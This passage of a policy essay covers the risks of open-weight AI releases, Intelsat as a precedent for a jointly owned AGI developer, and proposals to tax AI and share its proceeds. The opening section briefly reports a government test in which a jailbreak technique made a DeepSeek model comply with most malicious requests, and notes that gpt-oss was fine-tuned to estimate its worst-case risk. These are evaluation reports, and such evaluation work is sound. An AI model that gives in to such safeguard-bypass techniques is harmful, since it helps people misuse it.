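The permanence of a release is an argument both for and against open weights. A ministry that has downloaded Apertus need not worry about losing access, as many Pax Silica members do with American models. But a developer also could not withdraw a model that turned out to help people make weapons.

Open weights also let outsiders test a model thoroughly. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and ran them on its own servers. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The result supports both sides of the debate over open weights, because outsiders were able to find a serious weakness, but the model was already available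 for anyone to download.

Weak safeguards matter less if the model has little dangerous knowledge. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained it to try to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It remained less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, in both areas, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. This is the best kind of evidence for a release, because the researchers assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and comparing each model with those already available can hide a large total increase in danger. If each of ten releases were 5 per cent more dangerous than the one before, the last would be 63 per cent more dangerous than the model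 they started from.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. This filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities, and retraining them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the same kind of text restored little of the missing knowledge. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web. It also works best for specialised knowledge. Hacking is harder to remove because it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

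The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, recognises both these dangers and the benefits of open weights to people with few resources. It adds that no company can monitor what people do with open-weight models. Stinckwich and colleagues heard similar concerns about misuse from interviewees in both rich and poor countries.

The evidence supports publishing models like Apertus, which are useful to many people and add little to what attackers can already get. The evidence for publishing the most capable systems is much weaker. gpt-oss was safe to release partly because its abilities were limited, so past results are a poor guide to more capable models. The Alliance's minimum requirements don't limit dangerous capabilities or require testing what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. Very few developers of leading models would publish all their training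 data, so the strict data rule keeps most such models off the registry for now. If the Alliance relaxes that rule to admit the tuberculosis model, it will need a separate safety test for more powerful models.

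## Intelsat and proposals for a jointly owned AI developer

When a model is too dangerous to publish, countries could still share control of it by owning its developer together. Governments once did this with communications satellites. Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and ran the first worldwide system of them, and its members owned it jointly from 1964 until 2001.

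Satellite capacity is a private good, because a channel carrying one call cannot carry another and the operator can turn customers away. Intelsat's members therefore shared ownership without making the service a public good. ITSO (2018), the intergovernmental body that remained after 2001, traces the arrangement to a UN resolution that satellite communication should be available to every nation "on a global and non-discriminatory basis".

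### A leader that chose to share

The United States could have built the system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, points out that the country committed to a joint system before others had put any real pressure on it. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race, and officials hoped to win over developing countries. They also feared that AT&T, which carried almost all American international calls, would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

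In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to represent the United States. Two years later the United States signed an interim agreement with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the system reached every continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

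The interim terms gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Votes depended on estimates of international telephone traffic. These estimates also counted long-distance domestic calls to places such as Hawaii, which raised the American share. In return, the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later, by which time everyone expected its technical lead to have shrunk.

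Even in Intelsat's early years, the United States could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so some European votes were necessary. After 60 days of deadlock, 8.5 per cent was enough for certain decisions, including budgets and launches, so the Europeans could delay these but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

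### Owning in proportion to use

The permanent agreements, completed in 1971 and in force from 1973, tied ownership to use. Each country named a "signatory", usually its state telephone company, to invest on its behalf. A signatory responsible for 5 per cent of the use had to supply 5 per cent of the capital, and Intelsat recalculated the shares every year. The reason, according to a paper in *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), was that without regular adjustment, ownership and use would diverge, and members would have to transfer more and more money to one another to make up the difference.

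The Intelsat treaty weighted votes on the Board of Governors by investment, with two adjustments (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). Most domestic traffic did not count towards a country's vote, and no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total. The other governors each received an equal share of any excess.

Suppose that the board has 21 governors, that all traffic is international, and that Intelsat needs $80 million for new satellites.

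| Member | Share of use and investment | Payment for new satellites | Vote after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | $40 million | 40% |
| Medium-sized country | 5% | $4 million | 5.5% |
| Small country | 1% | $0.8 million | 1.5% |
| The other 18 together | 44% | $35.2 million | 53% |

The cap moves ten percentage points of the vote from the United States to the other 20 governors, half a point each. This raises the small country's vote by half but the medium-sized country's by only a tenth.

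The medium-sized country also pays for its calls, at the same rates as every other customer, and receives 5 per cent of whatever Intelsat pays back to its investors. If its share of use rises to 6 per cent the next year and the system is worth $300 million, it must buy another 1 per cent for $3 million. The money goes to members whose shares have fallen.

The board tried to reach unanimity. If it failed, a substantive proposal could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, however small their share of the votes. In the example, 18 governors could therefore overrule the United States, which had lost its veto and needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

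The 1971 agreements also reduced American influence in other ways. Each country had one vote in an Assembly that considered general policy, and COMSAT's role as manager ended in 1979. Members could also set up separate satellite systems more easily. They had to consult Intelsat first, but it could only make recommendations.

### Why the members sold it

The American investment share fell as other countries used the system more. It was 19 per cent by the time the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, published *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996). The share could also rise. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* records one annual increase of about two percentage points. When Intelsat became a private company in 2001, COMSAT held 21.8 per cent, still four times as much as the next largest owner.

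By then Intelsat had lost its near-monopoly. The United States began to encourage private competitors in 1984, and in 1988 PanAmSat became the first commercial company to start building a global system. Undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic. Competitors complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and that nobody could sue it. Its managers thought its member governments made decisions too slowly for a changing market.

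Intelsat's rules required equal prices, so when competition forced it to charge less in rich countries, it had to charge poor countries less as well. MacAskill and Hadshar think this helped turn rich members against Intelsat. The United States also had less reason to pay for goodwill once the Cold War was over. Developing countries were the most reluctant to change Intelsat, because many doubted that private companies would serve them.

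In 2000 Congress passed a law that made Intelsat's access to the American market depend on full privatisation. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and nearly all its other assets to a company in Bermuda, and the signatories received shares in proportion to their investment, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004). By then most of Intelsat's owners were private companies or becoming private, according to a Senate report. The small intergovernmental body that remained, with 149 member states, checks that the company keeps its promises to countries that depend on it.

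Joint ownership lasted 37 years and achieved what its founders wanted. But the voting rules did little to constrain the most powerful member once it preferred competition, because it could open its own market to rivals and set conditions on access to that market.

Joint ownership also gave governments a conflict of interest. Many signatories were state telephone monopolies that decided which satellite companies could operate in their countries. In a 1996 report, GAO warned that these signatories had a financial reason to favour Intelsat, and cited an analysis that found large markups on Intelsat's services. Governments that owned an AI developer and regulated its competitors would have the same conflict of interest.

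### An Intelsat for artificial general intelligence

MacAskill and Hadshar would apply the Intelsat model to AGI, which they define as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They argue that if governments decide to build AGI together, Intelsat deserves as much attention as the usual models, CERN and the Manhattan Project. They do not claim that governments should build AGI together.

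The proposals would keep Intelsat's weighted votes, larger majorities for important decisions and use of outside contractors. A few allies would agree on interim terms first and leave the harder questions for later. Members could also influence the direction of the technology. Intelsat chose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. These needed cheaper ground stations than AT&T's design, so they suited poor countries better. An AI project could similarly fund safe and useful applications and prohibit dangerous ones.

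Proposals for a jointly owned AI developer would change Intelsat's approach to access. AGI matters more to armies than communications satellites did, so the founders might have full access to the technology and later members only partial access. The profits could also be far larger than Intelsat's, which makes it both easier and more important to share them with countries outside the project.

A leading state might accept such terms because it would keep most control while others paid part of the cost. The United States also depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, since a Dutch company, ASML, makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the chips. A joint project could secure those supplies and attract researchers who would not work for a single government.

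One part of the Intelsat bargain would work poorly for a jointly owned AI developer. In 1964 the United States gave up long-term influence that it expected to lose anyway. If AGI instead widened the US lead, the United States would have little reason to accept weaker terms when an interim agreement on AI ended, and its partners would have less power to insist on them.

MacAskill later drafted a treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The treaty would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

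| | Intelsat after 1973 | MacAskill's AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | At most 40% | 52% |
| Ordinary decisions | Two-thirds of votes, or all but three governors | Simple majority, so the United States can decide alone |
| Major decisions | The same rule | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of the founders |
| Rival projects | Allowed after consultation | Members ban them |
| Countries outside | Pay the same rates as members | Restricted access and some free equity, if they stop training frontier models |

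The last row shows the most generous part of the plan. Countries that stop training frontier models would receive 10 per cent of the equity, half of it divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. If the project were worth $1 trillion and 150 countries with six billion people qualified, each country would receive equity worth $333 million plus about $8 per inhabitant, or about $500 million for a country of 20 million people. Countries that kept training such models would lose all trade in AI.

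The project's data centres would have off switches that leaders of every founding country could use. The developers would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI.

These safeguards would be hard to rely on. Splitting the weights protects a stored copy, but a model has to be unlocked to run, and half the data centres would be in the United States. A government that seized those data centres might be able to copy the weights from a running system or disconnect the switches. MacAskill recommends the encryption only if it is technically feasible.

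The voting rule also has a gap. The plan offers 23 per cent of the equity to later investors, including companies, but only countries may vote. If companies bought all of that equity and the project counted only voting shares, the United States' 52 per cent of the equity would give it 67.5 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds. The only remaining check on major decisions would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree.

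### Why CERN is a loose fit

People who want governments to build AI together more often propose a "CERN for AI" than an organization modeled on Intelsat. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has existed since 1954. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its council. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

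That last rule suits physics because a discovery about subatomic particles is a public good with hardly any immediate commercial or military use. The results of AGI research would be immediately valuable to companies and armies, and publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be reckless. CERN also has no commercial competitors, whereas an AI project would start behind several. CERN makes no profits, so it offers no guidance on dividing them. Equal votes would probably put off a country asked to supply most of the money and chips.

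CERN is a better model for safety research, whose results are mostly public goods. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, use it as a precedent for an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. They warn that companies might not let the researchers study their models closely enough, and that the project might draw safety specialists away from the companies that most need them.

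### Three designs that share less, or share differently

Ho and colleagues, including Bengio, also propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would develop advanced AI or buy access to it for countries that the market serves badly. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio calls for nonprofit laboratories in several countries to prepare defences in case regulation fails. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which was published at Oxford and which Bengio also helped to write, calls on mid-sized economies to build frontier models together.

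| | Frontier AI Collaborative | Bengio's network | Oxford blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments and AI companies | Nonprofit laboratories independent of governments | Mid-sized economies, called "bridge powers" |
| Funding | Member states and development programmes | Still to be settled | Members pool computing power and invest more |
| Control of weights | The supplier, or the Collaborative under strict security | No single laboratory in charge | Still to be settled |
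| Access for outsiders | Fair prices and training, perhaps in return for following safety rules | Protection from dangerous AI, more than use of the models | Businesses could buy models they trust |

The Collaborative resembles Gavi, the vaccine alliance, more than Intelsat. It could negotiate prices for poor countries, adapt models to their languages and train people to use them. Ho and colleagues suggest that it might also offer access as a reward to countries that adopt stricter safety rules or limit military AI. Access is an excludable good, so the Collaborative could use it to encourage countries to contribute to safety, which is a public good.

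They doubt it would do much for development, since poor countries face many obstacles besides lack of access. A general-purpose model is also hard to share widely without sharing its dangerous abilities. The Collaborative could reduce that risk by selling access through its own servers, but then it would have to refuse some requests from the governments that own it.

Bengio's network is the only one of the three designed mainly to supply a public good, since a defence against a rogue AI system would protect people everywhere. Because the network uses several laboratories, an accident, theft or seizure of power at one of them would not end the whole effort, but there would also be more places from which someone could steal a powerful model. A laboratory can only prepare for the strongest systems if it has one nearly as capable, so the network would need either the companies' cooperation or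 a great deal of money.

The Oxford blueprint is the most commercial of the proposals. It warns that countries without frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind. Banks, hospitals and other customers that need control over their AI might prefer a supplier from countries with strong data protection and courts. The project would serve its members, much as Pax Silica does, rather than humanity as a whole.

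### Who could afford it

Intelsat was cheap compared with current investment in AI. The 1971 agreements limited its capital to $500 million, or about $4 billion in today's money, unless members approved more. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest a combined total of more than $600 billion that year, most of it connected with AI. CERN's annual budget is also far smaller, at around $1.5 billion.

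MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if past trends continue, and would like his project to spend several times more than anyone else. Raising even $1 trillion would require about $580 billion from the United States, if countries that receive free equity pay nothing and the remaining owners cover their part. That is more than the whole Apollo programme cost after adjusting for inflation. The other eight founders would owe about $21 billion each on average. The forecast could easily be wrong, but these sums are far beyond what governments have ever spent on a joint scientific or commercial project.

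When MacAskill's note appeared in January 2026, no government had funded an AGI developer owned by several countries. The European Commission came closest in its rhetoric in February 2025, when it announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" and compared the plan to a CERN for AI. The fund would subsidise these very large data centres for European companies and researchers, but it would not create a jointly owned developer. Switzerland funded the Apertus model, but it belongs only to Swiss universities and trails the leading models. Bengio started a nonprofit laboratory, LawZero, in 2025 with about $30 million from private donors.

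### Catching up with private companies

A jointly owned AI developer would need more than money, because the leading companies already have the chips, the staff and years of unpublished experience. In the 1960s, the American government controlled the only Western rockets that could put a communications satellite into a useful orbit, and from 1965 it forbade launches of commercial communications satellites outside Intelsat. No government has comparable control over AI chips, nearly all of which are privately owned.

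MacAskill proposes hiring one or more of the leading companies and barring the rest from frontier AI development. The project would gain the hired companies' expertise at once, but Congress would have to bar some of the country's most valuable companies from continuing their main business. Those companies would fight such a law in court and in elections, and the winning contractor would gain enormous influence over the governments that depended on it.

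The Oxford partnership would have to catch up by itself. Abecassis and colleagues give a breakdown of the world's AI computing power similar to that of the UN's scientific panel, and put the European Union's share at 5 per cent. If every country outside the two leaders joined, the partnership could draw on at most 10 per cent. Its gap with any one American company would be smaller than its gap with the United States as a whole, because several companies divide the American 75 per cent. If five of them had equal shares, each would have 15 per cent. But the partners' chips already have other users. If the partnership could use a quarter of them, it would have 2.5 per cent of the world total.

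Abecassis and colleagues think existing and planned capacity could probably produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. Many of those 87 may already have well-paid jobs in California, so the figure shows only how many people the partnership could try to recruit.

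Airbus, one of their precedents, shows that European countries can overtake an American industry by working together, but it took from 1970 until 2003 to deliver more airliners in a year than Boeing. An AI partnership could succeed sooner by specialising in reliable systems for hospitals or factories, where the newest model is not always the best. However, it would then have less influence over how others build the most dangerous systems.

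### One developer or one more

MacAskill wants the international project to have a monopoly, at least for a time, because a developer without close rivals can slow down when it sees danger. He thinks even a pause of a few months would be hugely valuable. In 2026, companies acting alone could risk delays of only days or weeks, which gives his argument some force.

The same monopoly would put the world's most powerful technology under a single board. MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than one country is, because each member will demand protection from the others. That is a reasonable argument against a project run by the United States alone, but a weaker one against regulated private development, where companies can check one another and a government can restrain them all. MacAskill counts concentrated power among his main reservations,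 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather spread shares in private companies than copy either Intelsat or CERN.

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill calls the selection unrepresentative and unjust, but defends it as the only version the United States might accept. Other countries would receive money, access and promises about their sovereignty, but would have very little power to enforce those promises.

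The project would have a real monopoly only if China joined. The treaty invites China to join later, and leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make that easier. But China would be joining a project in which its main rival held most of the votes. If it refused, the project would have united China's competitors and given China a reason to speed up. Spending several times more on training would also bring dangerous systems closer. MacAskill accepts earlier AGI in return for more control over its development. That is worthwhile only if the project uses its lead to slow down, which its members might resist after investing hundreds of billions in the expectation of a return.

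The Oxford partnership carries the opposite risk, because it would add a developer to the race. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms put more into speed when the same resources are split among more of them, and a state-backed newcomer that has to justify its budget would face the same pressure. Ho and colleagues offer the counterargument that a capable neutral group could make a race less intense by making it less disastrous for any country to fall behind. This would work best if the group promised in advance to stay slightly behind the frontier, but a partnership founded to escape dependence on the leaders would find it difficult to make that promise.

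## Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds across borders

Governments can share in an AI developer's profits by taxing it, without owning it. Crowcroft and Nakib propose this in AI Distribution for All, the most practical of the three ideas in their essay. They want a tax on the capital value of AI, like the annual wealth tax that the economist Thomas Piketty recommends, and they think a low rate would be enough.

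A company could pay the tax in money, either to the government or to the people whose data it used, though Crowcroft and Nakib admit that these people may be hard to identify. It could also pay in kind, by letting people use its model for free or by maintaining a public version of its product. The essay gives no rate and does not say who would collect the tax across borders, but it proposes an unusual way to work out what each company owes.

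### Taxing the entropy of an answer

Crowcroft and Nakib first consider basing the tax on the data a company used for training. They call this naive, because companies mix public material with their own and outsiders may not be able to see all the data. They prefer to measure the entropy of the model's output.

In information theory, entropy is the average amount of surprise in a message, measured in bits. If each possible symbol *i* appears with probability pᵢ, the entropy per symbol is

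H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Text picked at random from the 26 letters and the space has log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits per character. English prose is far more predictable, since a *u* nearly always follows a *q* and readers can guess the ends of many words. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per character for someone who has read the preceding text.

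A thousand characters of gibberish therefore contain about 4,750 bits, and a thousand characters of good English about 1,000. At one cent per thousand bits, the tax on the gibberish would be nearly five times the tax on the English. A company could also avoid the tax without making its product worse. Developers control how much randomness is used in selecting a model's words. If they remove it, the model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so the entropy of the answer given the prompt is zero.

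Crowcroft and Nakib may have meant something else, because they want to tax short outputs that are "highly instructive". A tax office could try to measure how much an answer reduces the user's uncertainty, which would exempt gibberish. But this wouldn't measure how much the answer is worth. A doctor torn equally between two diagnoses gains exactly one bit of information from the right answer, as does someone who learns the result of a coin toss.

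The tax makes more sense if it is based on the market value of AI companies, which investors already estimate. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, so an annual tax of 1 per cent would raise $8.5 billion from OpenAI alone. A company that was losing money might have to pay in shares, and the AI business of a conglomerate such as Google has no separate market price. Other wealth taxes face similar problems, and governments could deal with them, if imperfectly.

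However, the essay's reason for the tax was the enclosure of public data, which market value does not directly measure. A developer that had paid for every page it used would owe as much as an equally valuable one that had paid for none. Governments could allow a deduction for licence fees, which would also give companies a reason to ask for consent, as Crowcroft and Nakib want.

### A tax on tokens

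Another approach is to tax the use of AI rather than its owners. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend research on a token tax, a surcharge on the words and parts of words that models process for their users. They worry that AI will take over paid work, which governments tax more heavily than capital. They cite a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in which the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP, is

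(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings respond to the tax. If ε is 0.5 and capital's share is 40 per cent, labour taxes can raise at most 46 per cent of GDP. If capital's share rises to 80 per cent, the maximum falls to 18 per cent.

Under the token tax, an AI company would pay each country's government a percentage of what it bills for tokens used there. Companies below a revenue threshold would be exempt, as would sales between businesses.

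Suppose people in a country of 50 million send 500 million requests a year to a foreign model, each using 4,000 tokens, for a total of 2 trillion tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the company bills $10 million, and a 10 per cent tax raises $1 million, or two cents per inhabitant. The sum is small, but the country receives it without having an AI company or a data centre of its own. A corporation tax would bring it little, because multinationals can book their profits elsewhere.

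A company might report too few tokens. Irwin and colleagues would therefore require the cloud provider that runs the model to check the count, in up to three stages:

- The provider compares the company's figures with its own logs, without looking inside the model. This is difficult because the same text can be split into tokens in several valid ways, and models also use hidden tokens when they reason.
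- If that fails, the authorities charge a norm rate based on average use. In the example, a company that reported only 1.2 trillion tokens would still pay for 500 million requests at 4,000 tokens each.
- As a last resort, the company must show outside auditors how its model generated the text.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the first two stages work, so for now the tax would depend on the third, which companies would probably resist to protect their trade secrets. But much of this system seems unnecessary for the tax they define. That tax is a percentage of the bill, so it can be calculated from invoices, which tax offices know how to audit. Many countries already charge value-added tax on foreign digital services this way. Counting tokens matters more if the government charges a fixed sum per token, or if users pay a flat subscription or nothing at all.

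A company can also download an open model and run it on its own chips, which leaves no bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. This is a lot of surveillance for a consumption tax, and it fits poorly with the exemption for business use, since a company that runs a model to do its own accounts is not a final consumer. The same exemption would spare an employer that replaced its clerks with AI agents, although the loss of such jobs is the main reason for the tax. Economists generally prefer not to tax business inputs, because this distorts how companies produce things. But if the aim is to avoid taxing inputs, a general sales tax would reach more of the value that AI creates, because it also covers what the employer sells.

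### Who could block it

One objection Irwin and colleagues answer is that the tax would discourage innovation or drive companies to other countries. They would exempt small firms and could delay the tax until AI profits reached transformative levels. Moving abroad would not help a company much, because it would owe the tax wherever its customers were.

Another objection is that governments should tax computing operations instead, because they are easier to audit. Irwin and colleagues respond with the example of a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If its developer halves the number of operations needed, a tax on operations also falls by half, although the website is worth as much as before. A fixed charge per token would stay the same. But the percentage tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would also fall by half if competition led the developer to halve its price.

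The most serious objection is that the United States or China could use its power to stop other countries from adopting the tax. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax the revenue of digital companies, most of which are American. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition could resist such pressure, and point out that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. Such resistance may protect a European tax, but the poorer countries the token tax is meant to help have much less bargaining power.

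### A promise made before the profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, in which an AI developer commits to donate a share of its profits if they become extremely large compared with the world economy. The commitment costs the developer little at the time, because such profits are unlikely, and it may improve the developer's reputation.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If a company promised to give away a fifth of any profit above 1 per cent of world output, it would owe nothing on the first $1.2 trillion. On a profit of $2 trillion, it would pay $160 billion. But ten companies that earned $1 trillion each would pay nothing, although their combined profits would be five times as large. Such a promise therefore works best when one company dominates, and it may never apply if competition passes most of the gains to users.

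No leading developer appears to have adopted a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest when it capped its investors' returns, because any profit above the cap would have gone to its nonprofit. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, found no other company in the AI supply chain that had to distribute profits above a threshold. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025 and instead gave its nonprofit about 26 per cent of the shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but this status does not oblige it to give away any profit.

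Dennis and colleagues recognize that companies might hesitate to keep a pledge once the windfall arrives, because directors usually have a duty to shareholders and the reputation gained from the pledge may be worth far less than the money. They think companies would be more likely to keep a promise that was legally binding from the start.

### What rich countries could share

In their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" to mean any effort to speed up other countries' access to AI's benefits. They describe three motives for it. The first two are to help poorer countries grow faster and to help them develop and regulate AI for themselves. The third is to gain influence. For instance, a leading state might offer AI to countries that adopt its safety standards or help enforce its export controls.

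| What is shared | Examples | Motive it serves best | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Subsidised computing, training for engineers, open datasets | Self-determination | Recipients build dangerous systems, or lack the other resources they need |
| Access to systems | Lower prices, subsidies, open models | Economic growth | Misuse, and dependence on the supplier |
| Income | Cash payments, foreign aid, shares in AI companies | Economic growth | Nobody wants to pay, or officials misuse the money |

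The motives can conflict. Cloud computing is easy to share because the provider can adjust or withdraw it at any time. That suits a government that wants influence, but it leaves the recipient open to pressure. Giving a country its own chips would make it more independent, but the chips would be of little use without engineers and reliable electricity.

Cheaper access would help many people. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Companies such as Netflix charge less in poorer countries because it is profitable, but no leading AI developer did so when Dennis and colleagues wrote. OpenAI has since introduced a plan in India for less than $5 a month. Lower prices would not help the third of the world's people who lack reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37 per cent of people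 were online in 2023.

Benefit sharing could also give countries less reason to race to build powerful AI, because they would lose less by coming second. But sharing the technology itself could bring a trailing country close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. This is an argument for sharing income instead, which does not directly give the recipient dangerous capabilities. The recipient can also spend the money on things it needs more than AI, such as clinics.

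Income is hard to divide fairly. If the 193 members of the UN split the $160 billion windfall equally, each would receive about $830 million, or about $83,000 for each of Tuvalu's 10,000 people and 57 cents for each person in India. Dividing it by population would give everyone $20. Dennis and colleagues also ask whether the money should go to governments, some of which might misuse it, or directly to individuals, which would mean outsiders deciding how to spend large sums inside another country.

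Some of AI's benefits will spread without deliberate sharing. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models from Meta, and the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. Dennis and colleagues accept that deliberate sharing may be unnecessary, but doubt that rich countries would share enough if it were needed. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in foreign aid.

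### Humanity's knowledge, America's dividend

In 2026, politicians proposed many AI taxes, mostly to pay for spending at home. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for local, state and federal governments in the United States, from a fee on the water that data centres use to a tax on windfall profits. Senator Elizabeth Warren was a leading supporter of taxing the industry, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). One bill would tax AI tokens to pay for housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use taxes on technology companies to address job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund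 in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders made the largest proposal in June. It is a single tax that would take half the stock of the biggest American AI companies, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions that harmed the public. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, which would have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, considered the bill unlikely to become law.

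OpenAI's proposals are much smaller. In April it suggested a public wealth fund that would pay the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By July it was discussing giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted other leading American developers to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Some investors thought the offer was a publicity stunt.

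Both plans would give the government a financial interest in companies it regulates, as Intelsat's member governments had. A government that owned part of OpenAI would gain from approving the release of a new model and lose from delaying it. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this objection to the Sanders bill and also points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

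Sanders justifies the tax by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", much as Crowcroft and Nakib argue. But that reason gives Americans no better claim to the money than anyone else. The table shows how much the choice of recipients matters if each fund pays out 5 per cent of its value a year.

| Fund | Value | Annual payout | Per person in the United States | Per person worldwide |
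|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | About $1,030 | About $44 |
| 5 per cent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | About $6 | About 27 cents |

A payment of $44 is small for an American, but it is nearly 4 per cent of average annual income even in the richest country that the World Bank classed as low-income in 2023. A worldwide dividend would therefore do more to reduce poverty, but the people who would gain most could not vote for the senators who would have to approve it. Dennis and colleagues mention an alternative in which a group of governments would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. This would avoid seizing anything, but the governments would first have to find the money.

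### What the global minimum tax shows

In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits wherever they operate. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, ran the negotiations. The rule covers groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, which include the largest technology companies.

The agreement discourages free riding by letting other countries collect the tax that a low-tax country does not. If a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, it pays $10 million less than the 15 per cent minimum. The low-tax country can collect that $10 million itself. If it does not, the parent company's home country can, and if that country also declines, other countries where the group operates may collect it. A tax haven that refuses to take part therefore loses the revenue to another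 government without lowering the company's tax bill. This example omits an exemption for some profits linked to staff and equipment, which does not change the principle.

The design failed to bind the United States, the agreement's most powerful member, which got the terms changed. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress then drafted a tax to punish investors from countries that applied the back-up rules to American companies, but dropped it in June after the other G7 governments agreed to exempt those companies. In January 2026 the wider group, by then 147 countries and territories, accepted the exemption. The agreement survived, and American companies still owe the top-up tax in countries that charge it on profits earned there.

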